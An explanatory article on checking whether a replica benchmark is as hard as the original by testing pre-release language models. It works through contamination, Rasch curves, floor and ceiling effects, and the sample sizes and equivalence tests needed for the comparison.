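# Using Pre-Release Language Models to Check That a Replica Benchmark Is as Hard as the Original

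## Why a benchmark is replicated and why the replica must be equally hard

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. HumanEval has short programming problems, which are graded by running the model's code. Developers and researchers use such scores to rank models.

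Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models largely on web text, so a model may have learned a test's answers before taking it. To measure how much this has raised a model's score, researchers write a replica, a new set of questions that has never been online and is meant to match the original in content, style and difficulty. A lower score on the replica suggests that the original score is inflated, provided that the two sets are equally hard. If the replica is harder, even a model that has seen neither set will score lower on it. One way to check is to test older models, whose training data ends before the original came out, on both sets. These models cannot have learned from the original, so any difference between their two scores beyond chance must come from the questions. Researchers have used this check on replicas of two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

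### How test questions get into training data

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. As Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* explains, a model knows only what was in that data, and its knowledge of rare or recent matters is thin. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common routes:

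- A web crawl picks up the benchmark's own files.
- Blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups of solutions repeat the questions.
- Collections of sample questions and answers, which developers use in a later stage of training, include similar items.
- Someone adds the test on purpose to raise the score.

According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even benchmarks behind an access gate can end up in training data, because copies also spread through code repositories and discussion forums.

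*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts exact copies of test questions as contamination, along with texts that have the same meaning and texts from roughly the same distribution, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. Training on a thousand similar questions should help a model on both the original and the replica, so comparing the two scores won't reveal most of the effect of this last kind of contamination.

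There is strong recent evidence that some models can reproduce benchmark questions exactly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants). Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, and kept writing after its answer. Another test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%.

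Such figures show that a model was exposed to test questions, but it is harder to tell how much the exposure raised its score. The same researchers recomputed each score, counting every leaked question as wrong, and ERNIE's GSM8K result fell from 91.2 to 17.2. But a capable model would have solved many of those problems anyway, so the detected leaks added at most 74 points, and possibly far fewer.

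In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect by controlling what the models were trained on. Singh wrote tasks whose answers depend on private facts that nobody could work out, then trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a commercial model, so they need a second set of questions. Comparing the model's scores on leaked and unleaked questions from the original benchmark is not enough because, as Singh points out, the two groups may differ in difficulty.

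### Why most benchmarks have no holdout set

The ideal second set is a holdout set. The makers choose it at random from the same collection of questions and keep it hidden while developers build their models. Random selection makes the hidden part as hard as the public part, apart from chance, and secrecy keeps it out of training data. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on these two properties. If a model does better on the public part by more than chance allows, it must be because that part was published.

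Benchmark makers usually release all their questions, which lets other researchers repeat a result or find a faulty question. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private behind a public leaderboard and acknowledges that this makes results harder to reproduce. A private set can also take a lot of work to write. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, in a balanced split of 615 public and 205 private. Each problem took about 11 hours of work, so about 2,250 hours went into questions that outsiders cannot inspect. The split lets Patel and colleagues test for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two parts. They also have a good baseline, because all 820 problems were private when they scored their first models, so exposure cannot explain any gap between the two parts for those models.

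Benchmark makers have to set a holdout aside before publication. If they put the whole benchmark online years ago, the remaining option is to write a replica.

### Why a later replica may differ in difficulty

A replica lacks the random selection that guaranteed equal difficulty. Different people write the new questions, at a different time, from sources that have changed, and they seldom know every choice the first team made. Because sets built separately by different teams may come from different distributions, Haimes and colleagues treat the claim that the distributions are the same as a hypothesis to test. They require a replica to pass four tests of similarity, including the comparison with older models, before they call it a retro-holdout.

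Even a carefully built replica can differ greatly in difficulty from the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They took new images from the same sources, used a similar upload period for ImageNet, and reused the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

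Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder. They found little evidence that ten years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the later, more accurate models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test, lost less accuracy than the early ones. When the team kept only the easiest images from its pool of candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. Comparing a single model's scores on the two tests would not have been enough to distinguish harder images from overfitting.

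Even rewording a question can change how hard it is. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared published questions with paraphrases. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the right ending for a short passage, models with no deliberate exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, as large a gap as for models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. The rewording had made the wrong endings harder to rule out.

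### The score gap as difficulty plus inflation

Recht and colleagues split the difference between two test results into a part due to adaptation to the old test, a part due to the change of distribution, and random sampling error. A simpler version will do here. Leave chance aside for the moment, and let the score gap G(m) be model m's accuracy on the original minus its accuracy on the replica, in percentage points. Then

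**G(m) = D(m) + I(m)**

Both parts depend on a hypothetical accuracy, which is what the same model would have scored on the original if the original had never been public. Inflation, I(m), is the model's actual accuracy on the original minus this hypothetical accuracy. The difficulty part, D(m), is the hypothetical accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the replica. D(m) is positive if the replica is harder for that model and negative if it is easier.

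Nobody can observe the imagined accuracy of a new model. For a pre-release model, one whose training data ends before the original came out, the imagined and the actual accuracy are the same. Its inflation is zero, and its score gap measures D alone:

G(old) = D(old)

The quantity of interest is the inflation of a newer model:

I(new) = G(new) − D(new)

D(new) is unknown, so the method uses D(old) instead. The estimate of inflation is then G(new) − G(old), which is wrong by exactly D(new) − D(old). **The method has to assume that D(new) = D(old), meaning that the replica is harder or easier than the original by the same number of percentage points for both models.** The definition of a replica does not guarantee this, and the case for the check depends on how close D(new) is to D(old).

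Suppose a new model scores 80 on the original and 70 on the replica, a gap of 10 points. If an old model scores 45 on both, the two sets look equally hard, and the estimate of inflation is the full 10 points. If the old model instead scores 48 on the original and 42 on the replica, the replica looks harder, and subtracting the old model's gap of 6 lowers the estimate to 4. If the old model scores 42 on the original and 48 on the replica, the replica looks easier, so the new model's 10-point gap hides some of the inflation, and the estimate rises to 16.

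All three readings rely on the assumption. In the second case, if the replica is 10 points harder for the new model and only 6 points harder for the old one, the new model has no inflation and the 4-point estimate is wrong. The CIFAR-10 results give reason to doubt the assumption. If difficulty explains the whole drop, D was about 3 points for the best model and more than 12 for the weakest, on the same pair of test sets.

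*CoEval* (2026) applies the subtraction to real scores. Researchers trained a small open model to memorize 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 fresh ones. Before this training, the model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones, a gap of about 10 points. Afterwards it scored 100% and 74%, a gap of 26, and the researchers attributed the 16-point increase to memorization. But the training also raised its score on the fresh questions by 21 points. The 16-point figure is right only if the fresh questions were still about 10 points harder for the improved model.

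Haimes and colleagues instead use old models to help decide whether to accept a replica. If the old models' gaps are statistically compatible with zero and the replica passes the other three tests, they attribute a newer model's entire gap to inflation. This relies on the same assumption, with D(old) set to zero.

### Why the training cutoff decides what counts as pre-release

Haimes and colleagues define a pre-release model as one whose training cutoff falls before the release of the original benchmark. The model's own release date is a poor substitute, because developers finish collecting text well before they release a model. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, its successor Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. All three would be pre-release models for a benchmark that appeared in February 2026, regardless of when each was released. Selecting by release date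 would exclude any model that came out after the benchmark, and such models tend to be the strongest ones available for the check. It can also admit models that should be excluded, because a developer may keep training a model under the same name after its release.

In a preliminary analysis, Xiao and Cheng used release dates as a stand-in for exposure, but they had too few models that predated the benchmarks. For nine of the 11 benchmarks, none of the 12 models was older than the benchmark. A larger collection of 69 models added only a few old, weak ones. On GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was then positive or negative depending on how they averaged over the questions. The estimate became stable only for a benchmark where the older and newer models overlapped in ability.

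A single cutoff date is a simplification. Ai2, a research institute that publishes the training data of its Olmo models, notes that some parts of a model's data are newer than others. Only the newest part matters for this check, because pages collected before the benchmark existed cannot contain it. When the training data is public, as Olmo's is, researchers can also search it for the benchmark's questions.

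### Current comparisons that leave difficulty uncontrolled

Researchers now commonly compare models' scores on public questions with their scores on private or altered ones, often without checking that the two sets are equally hard. One example is ArxivRoll, which Liang, Yu and colleagues describe in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* Every six months, they generate a new private test from recent scientific preprints. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the passage that comes next. After one round of use, they publish the questions and retire them. To measure how much public tests overestimate a model's ability, they pair public and private tests from the same field and divide the difference in accuracy by the average of the two accuracies. A model that scores 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 0.67.

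This keeps the private questions out of training data but does not control for difficulty. An appendix to *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), the preprint of the same work, names MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro as the main public tests. An economics exam question and a scrambled paragraph from an economics paper have little in common beyond their field, so D could have almost any value.

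The results suggest that it is large for some models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has the highest overestimation score in the published table, 1.41. It scored 3.4% on the private computer-science questions about the next passage, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 37.8%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would give 25%. The 3.4% score almost certainly reflects answers that were in the wrong format or ran past the limit of 50 tokens (word fragments), and the formula counts the shortfall as overestimation.

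The same doubt applies to a comparison from November 2026. MaxxBench consists of 89 programming tasks from the public benchmark DeepSWE with altered requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. The paper suggests that the models have overfitted to the familiar tasks. That may be right, but the alterations could also have made the tasks harder. Without scores on both sets from a model that predates DeepSWE, we can't tell how much of the 13-to-16-point drop is due to added difficulty.

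Liang and colleagues included an old model, GPT-J-6B, from 2021, three years before MMLU-Pro. They treated it as one more model to rank. It would have been a poor measure of difficulty because it scored between 8% and 12.5% on the private sentence-ordering questions, well below chance.

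## Why very weak and very strong models hide differences in difficulty

GPT-J-6B did so badly on those private questions that it would probably have done badly on an easier set too. Similarly, when researchers run a pre-release model on an original benchmark and its replica, the model may get equal scores because the two sets are equally hard, or because it can't answer the questions that make one set harder. A simple equation from educational testing shows which models can reveal a difference in difficulty.

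### The Rasch curve

Item response theory, which many large testing programmes use, deals with each answer separately instead of with the total score. It puts test takers and questions on the same scale, so that one can compare a person's ability with a question's difficulty. Its main assumption, as Livingston (2020) explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, is that the chance of a correct answer depends on only one characteristic of the test taker, namely ability. The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in the 1960s, also lets questions differ in only one way, their difficulty. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, gives the formula:

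**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))**

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% with one more unit of ability and 88% with two more, and falls to 27% with one unit less and 12% with two less. The graph of this chance against ability is an S-shaped curve, steepest where ability equals difficulty and nearly flat at both ends. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and most values for human test takers lie between −3 and +3.

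Researchers now apply the curve to language models by treating each model as a test taker. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses it to estimate the difficulty of individual questions from many models' answers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, medicine and other fields.

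The examples below use invented difficulties. They assume that no model has seen the original and that each set has enough questions to make sampling error negligible. Every score gap therefore equals D, the part caused by a difference in difficulty.

### A replica that is harder throughout

Suppose every question in the original has difficulty 0 and every question in the replica has difficulty 0.5, so the replica is half a unit harder for every model. The table gives the percentage scores the Rasch curve predicts, with the gaps calculated before rounding. The last column gives the gap if the questions have four options and models guess when they don't know the answer.

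| Ability | Original | Replica | Score gap | Gap with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| −3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A model of ability 0 loses 12 points on the replica, which is half a unit harder than the original, and a drop that large is easy to detect. A model of ability −5 loses only 0.3 points, because it scored less than one point on the original. This is a floor effect. The model fails nearly everything on both sets, as GPT-2 did on GSM8K and its replica, so we can learn almost nothing from its scores about which set is harder. A model of ability 5 shows a ceiling effect, because it answers nearly everything correctly and the extra difficulty is too small to make it fail.

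The sizes of these gaps depend on the slope of the curve, which is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The expected gap is roughly the slope times the difference in difficulty. For a difference of half a unit, the gap is roughly 12.5 points for a model that scores about 50%, 4.5 points for one that scores 10%, and half a point for one that scores 1%.

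These figures also show how the subtraction G(new) − G(old) can be wrong even when the replica is harder by the same amount for every model. If the old model has ability −3 and the new one ability 0, their gaps are 1.8 and 12.2 points, so the subtraction gives about 10 points of inflation for a model that has none. If the old model has ability 0 and the new one ability 3, the estimate is about 9 points too low, enough to hide substantial real inflation. If the best models were close to the ceiling, a fixed difference in difficulty could also explain why they lost the least accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images.

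The accuracy of weak language models does reach a floor in practice. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) sorted questions by the share of models that failed them and plotted each model's accuracy against that share. The stronger small models lost accuracy gradually as the questions got harder, while the weaker ones dropped to a low level soon after the easy questions and stayed there. The weaker models would therefore score about the same on any two sets of questions from that flat region, even if the stronger models found one set much harder.

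### What guessing does to the gap

On a multiple-choice test, even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right. Baker describes a version of the curve with a guessing parameter, c, which is the chance of a correct answer by guessing alone:

**P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))**

With four equally attractive options, c is 0.25. The curve runs from 25% to 100% instead of 0% to 100%, so every gap shrinks by a quarter.

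Guessing also makes a weak model's score look more informative than it is. With four options per question, a model of ability −3 now scores 28.6% on the original and 27.2% on the replica, almost entirely by luck. Even a model that scores 40% gets only about 20% of the questions by ability and guesses the rest. The slope at that score is 0.12, compared with 0.24 on a test without guessing, so the same difference in difficulty would produce a gap of about 6 points instead of 12. A four-option test is most sensitive to a difference in difficulty when the model scores 62.5%, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

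### Equal averages, different spreads

Two sets can have the same average difficulty and still suit different models. The difficulty profile, or how a set's questions are spread from easy to hard, also matters.

Suppose again that every original question has difficulty 0. This time half the replica's questions have difficulty −2 and the other half have difficulty +2, so the average is still 0. Without guessing, the predicted scores are:

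| Ability | Original | Split replica | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 6.1 | −4.3 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 25.9 | −14.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 74.1 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 93.9 | 4.3 |

A model of ability 0 scores 50% on both sets, because what it gains on the replica's easy half exactly offsets what it loses on the hard half. Its scores don't show that the sets differ, even though they are far from the floor and the ceiling. A new model of ability 2 already answers most questions of medium difficulty, so it gains little on the easy half, but it fails half of the hard questions and scores 14 points lower on the replica. Researchers who had tested only the model of ability 0 would accept the replica and report the new model's 14-point drop as inflation.

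A weaker old model would make the subtraction less accurate. At ability −2, the replica looks easier by 14 points. Subtracting that from the new model's gap gives an inflation estimate of 28 points, although the true value is zero.

### The schoolchild example

Haimes and colleagues describe a similar problem in an appendix. They imagine giving an elementary school pupil two tests, one covering school mathematics up to the final year and the other covering the first eight years of school and then university mathematics. The tests clearly differ in difficulty, but the pupil will score about the same on both because they can do neither high-school algebra nor university analysis.

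The Rasch curve gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose half of each test is lower-school questions of difficulty 0, and the other half has difficulty 4 on the school test and 7 on the university test. A pupil of ability 0 scores about 26% on the school test and 25% on the university test. A school leaver of ability 5 scores 86% and 56%, a gap of about 31 points.

The pupil's 26% is well above zero, but all the correct answers come from the part that the two tests share. The pupil scores zero on the part where they differ. A total score well above zero can therefore hide a floor effect. Before trusting an old model that scores 26% or even 50% on both sets, researchers need to know whether it can answer any of the harder questions.

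Haimes and colleagues describe this problem only for weak old models, but models near a perfect score hide differences in the same way. A mathematician of ability 10 would score 99.9% on the school test and 97.6% on the university test, and it would be hard to tell from those scores that the university test was far harder. Old models are seldom that strong, but they can still score near 100% on an easy benchmark. A new model near the ceiling also has a small D, so a large gap measured with an old model of middling ability would be the wrong amount to subtract from it.

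### A limit on the error

Sun and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to both kinds of mismatch. They treat a benchmark as a distribution of questions by difficulty, and a model's accuracy as a function of difficulty. They then ask how much the difference between two models' scores can change when that distribution changes.

They had in mind a benchmark and the mix of difficulties that its users care about, but the theorem also covers an original and its replica. Take a new and an old model, neither of which has seen the original. The new model's lead over the old one on the original, minus its lead on the replica, is exactly D(new) − D(old). This is the error in the estimate of inflation, and the theorem gives

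**|D(new) − D(old)| ≤ L × W**

W is the smallest average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one profile into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the two models' accuracies changes as questions get harder.

For the split replica, W is 2, because every question would have to move two units even though the averages are equal. For models of ability 0 and 2, L is about 0.165, so the limit is 33 points. This is well above the actual error of 14 points, but the limit still shows two ways to keep the error small. W is small when the replica's profile is close to the original's, and L is small when the old model's accuracy falls with difficulty in nearly the same way as the new model's. A strong old model makes L smaller, so the replica doesn't have to match the original as closely.

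Giving a replica a typical spread of question difficulty isn't enough to match the original's profile, because that spread varies a lot between benchmarks. Sun and colleagues compared each of their 25 benchmarks with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the whole difficulty range to be evenly spread.

### Whether old and new models find the same questions hard

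So far, the questions have had the same order of difficulty for every model, because Rasch curves all have the same shape and never cross. Real questions also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Livingston gives an example of two questions that are both easy for able test takers, although one is much harder than the other for everyone else.

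Curves of different steepness can cross. Baker works through two questions that both have difficulty 1, one with a discrimination of 1 and the other with a discrimination of 0.5. A test taker of ability −3 has a 2% chance of answering the steeper question correctly and a 12% chance on the flatter one. At ability 3, the chances are 88% on the steeper question and 73% on the flatter one. If an original had only the steep kind and its replica only the flat kind, the weak model would score about 10 points higher on the replica and the strong model about 15 points lower, even though the difficulty profiles matched perfectly.

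More able test takers miss some questions more often than less able ones do. Baker attributes this to badly written questions or to misinformation common among able students. A benchmark of popular misconceptions could easily contain such questions, since a model has to learn a misconception before it can repeat it.

Discrimination seems harder to preserve than difficulty in a new version of a question. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted curves to the answers of more than 100 language models on translated versions of MMLU and of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Across 11 languages, difficulty was the most stable property of a question and discrimination the least. They traced the instability to particular questions that shifted in translation. Unlike a translation, a replica has to change the content of the question,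 so it would probably preserve discrimination less well.

A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. To detect this, testing specialists match the groups on ability and then compare their answers question by question. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, applies the method to language models. It compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, and 48 closed models with 33 open ones. An item functions differently if models with the same fitted ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. The closed models pass 78% of the items on average and the open ones 51%, but this gap is not evidence of differential functioning because it doesn't compare models of the same ability.

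This method could compare old models with new ones, but only on the replica. On the original, a leaked question becomes easier for models exposed to it than for other models of the same ability, and in the analysis this would look the same as a real change in what models find hard. The method also needs old and new models of similar ability, which Xiao and Cheng had great trouble finding for most benchmarks.

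None of these studies compares models by age, so the evidence about old and new models is indirect. Some of it comes from TruthfulQA, which has two sets of questions. The first contains only questions that a version of GPT-3 failed to answer correctly, and the second was written afterwards without this filter. Haimes and colleagues found that two other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered set. The filter had selected questions that were hard for GPT-3 in particular, and these may not be as hard for a newer model with different weaknesses.

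Two models can have different strengths even when their total scores are almost identical. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two models built on Llama-3-70B differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other was better at a type of logic puzzle. Neither Rasch curves nor curves that differ in steepness can represent this, because both predict that the abler model has the better chance on every question. Luo and colleagues therefore gave each model and each question a position on a map, and lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer as the distance between them grew.

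Some of the differences have little to do with knowledge. Two versions of Mistral 7B scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous misspellings of names. The first did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the second about 35 points better when it was C. If a replica's answer key had more As and fewer Cs than the original's, one model would score higher on the replica and the other would score lower. Shuffling the options would fix this, but the replica could still have a different mix of adjectives and logic puzzles from the original.

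Agreement among several weak models also doesn't establish that the replica is as hard as the original. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions and compared which questions each model failed. The weaker open models failed largely the same questions, while the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, had the most unusual set of failures. If this holds more widely, three weak pre-release models with equal scores on both benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and a strong new model may fail different questions.

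Methods that predict benchmark scores from a few questions give a rough idea of how badly the patterns of weak models carry over to strong ones. They learn from some models' answers which questions models tend to get right or wrong together, then use a new model's answers to a small sample to predict its score on the whole benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. The predictions were good for models similar to those the methods had learned from but got sharply worse for more accurate ones.

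Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) repeated the experiment in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. When their best method learned from 30 models of all abilities, its typical error was 1.9 points. When it learned only from the weaker half and had to predict the top 30%, the error was 11.4 points. Some of this increase is a statistical artefact, because a formula fitted to low scores tends to predict low scores. The error of a method that used item response curves rose less, from 2.4 to 4.3 points. For the strong models, both methods were less accurate than simply averaging the answers to a random tenth of the questions, which had an error of 3.8 points.

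The order of difficulty can change even more between people and models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested 21 models on exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. More than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the questions in the hardest third. That could be because the models were strong, but the difficulties estimated from their right and wrong answers also matched the students' difficulties less well than the models' own guesses of difficulty did.

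### Why the check needs models of several abilities

If a single pre-release model scores equally on both sets, the replica could be the good one or the split one, and testing several models can show which. The gaps stay near zero at every ability for a good replica. For a replica that is harder throughout, they are positive everywhere and largest in the middle. For the split replica, they are negative for weak models and positive for strong ones, so testing a model of ability −2 would have revealed the mismatch that didn't show up at ability 0.

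Haimes and colleagues write that with many models of varying capability, the difficulty test and a simple human assessment would probably be enough to validate a replica. They add that pre-release models are almost certain to be weaker than current ones, so they try to raise the older models' scores by prompting.

Sun and colleagues give a good example of how to select models when they can be of any age. For most of their benchmarks, they used 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. They ranked the candidates by ability, divided the ranking into equal intervals and took one model from each, plus a few extra from the top and bottom. Their difficulty estimates changed little when they left out any one model. A researcher who needs pre-release models may find none strong enough for the upper intervals.

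A model is most useful for questions whose difficulty is close to its ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows this for the general problem of choosing test questions. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a study of reasoning failures, kept only the levels of a logic task on which a model's accuracy was between 30% and 90%, a rule it calls ad hoc. No single level suited all the models, because Qwen3-14B scored above 90% at every level tested, while Llama3-8B scored below 30% at the harder ones.

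For the pre-release check, a band like this makes more sense for groups of questions than for total scores. Researchers could sort both sets by a rough sign of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a solution, and compare the old models' scores group by group. This would catch the schoolchild's problem, because the pupil's score on the upper half of either test would be close to zero. It would also show which part of the replica the old models can be used to check. If none of them can answer the hardest fifth of the questions, their equal scores don't show whether that fifth is equally hard in both sets, and a strong new model may lose most of its points there.

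## How many questions the comparison needs

Even an old model of suitable ability can show a misleading score gap, because the original and its replica each contain a limited number of questions. The replica may happen to include a few more hard questions than the original, or the model may make more lucky guesses on one set. The invented examples above assumed sets large enough for such accidents to cancel out. In real sets they often don't, so the number of questions limits how small a difference in difficulty the check can detect.

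### The two-proportion test

Haimes and colleagues compare an old model's two scores with a standard test for the difference between two proportions. Suppose the model answers 56 of 100 original questions correctly and 48 of 100 replica questions, a gap of 8 points. The test starts by assuming that the sets are equally hard. In that case the best estimate of the model's accuracy, p, comes from both sets together, which is 104 out of 200, or 52%. With n1 questions in one set and n2 in the other, the standard error, or typical size of a gap that arises by chance, is

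**standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2))**

The standard error here is 7.1 points, so the 8-point gap is 1.13 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this gap is not significant. If the model had answered 560 of 1,000 questions correctly on the original and 480 of 1,000 on the replica, the standard error would be 2.2 points. The gap would then be 3.6 standard errors, which would be strong evidence that the replica is harder.

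The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of that size has about an even chance of being detected, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detection, called 80% power, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The table gives approximate values, in percentage points, for a model that scores around 50%. The fourth row has the sizes of GSM8K's test set and its replica.

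| Questions in original and replica | 95% margin | Difference detected with 80% power | Chance of missing a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 83% |
| 100 and 100 | 13.9 | 19.8 | 71% |
| 500 and 500 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 11% |
| 1,319 and 1,205 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| 1,570 and 1,570 | 3.5 | 5.0 | below 0.1% |

Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 questions in each set. The number grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 2.5-point difference would take four times as many.

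The smaller set limits the precision of the comparison. With 1,319 questions in the original and 50 in the replica, the margin of error is still 14 points. A small original is a worse problem than a small replica, because nobody can add questions to it. HumanEval has 164 problems, so even with unlimited questions in the replica, the check could not reliably detect a difference below about 11 points.

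These numbers are higher than those usually recommended for benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which two models differ by 3 points. Both models answer the same questions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and the example leaves out randomness in the models' answers. The difficulty check compares one model's scores on two different sets of questions, so the variation doesn't cancel out, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,360 questions in each set.

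The comparison needs many more questions with a weak model, because the gap between its scores on the two sets shrinks faster than the noise. For the previous section's replica, which was half a unit harder throughout, detecting the mismatch takes about 260 questions per set with a model that scores 50% on the original, 870 with one that scores 10%, and 8,200 with one that scores 1%.

### When a hundred questions count as fewer

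The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of related questions using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school problems into templates and fills them with new details. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates.

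Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how alike a model's results are within a source. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten variants per template. A hundred such questions carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The loss was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two code repositories carried about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A team that writes a replica by varying a few ideas many times should divide its number of questions by the design effect before using the table.

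Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the margin of error, but only up to a point. Miller splits the noise in a score into two parts: which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and the randomness of the model's answers. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, answer randomness makes up two thirds of the variance, and repeated sampling can remove nearly all of it. With 100 questions in each set, the margin would fall from 14 points to 8, and reducing it further would take more questions. For a model that answers without written reasoning, researchers can get the same benefit in a single run by recording the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

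### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Haimes and colleagues count a replica as passing if the test finds no significant difference. Under this rule, a team that writes fewer questions is more likely to pass, whatever the quality of its work. In the last column of the table, a replica that is 10 points harder passes 83% of the time if each set has 50 questions, and 11% of the time with 500.

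As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. Researchers state a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then test two claims, that the true difference is at least as large as the margin in one direction and that it is at least that large in the other. If they can reject both claims, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin.

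Suppose they choose a margin of 5 points, and an old model answers 1,010 of 2,000 original questions correctly and 990 of 2,000 replica questions. The gap is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.58. Following the recipe in Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017), they measure the distance from the gap to each end of the allowed range:

- To reject a replica that is at least 5 points easier, they compute (1 + 5)/1.58 = 3.79.
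- To reject one that is at least 5 points harder, they compute (1 − 5)/1.58 = −2.53.

Both one-sided tests succeed at the 5% level because each test statistic is beyond 1.645 in the right direction. The 90% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.6 points leads to the same decision because it lies entirely between −5 and 5.

Now suppose the model answers 101 of 200 and 99 of 200 correctly, the same percentages as before (50.5% and 49.5%). The ordinary test again finds no difference, but the standard error is 5 points, so the interval runs from −7.2 to 9.2 points and the equivalence test is inconclusive. With 50 questions per set and scores near 50%, the interval extends 16 points either side of the gap, so even two identical scores could not establish equivalence within 5 points.

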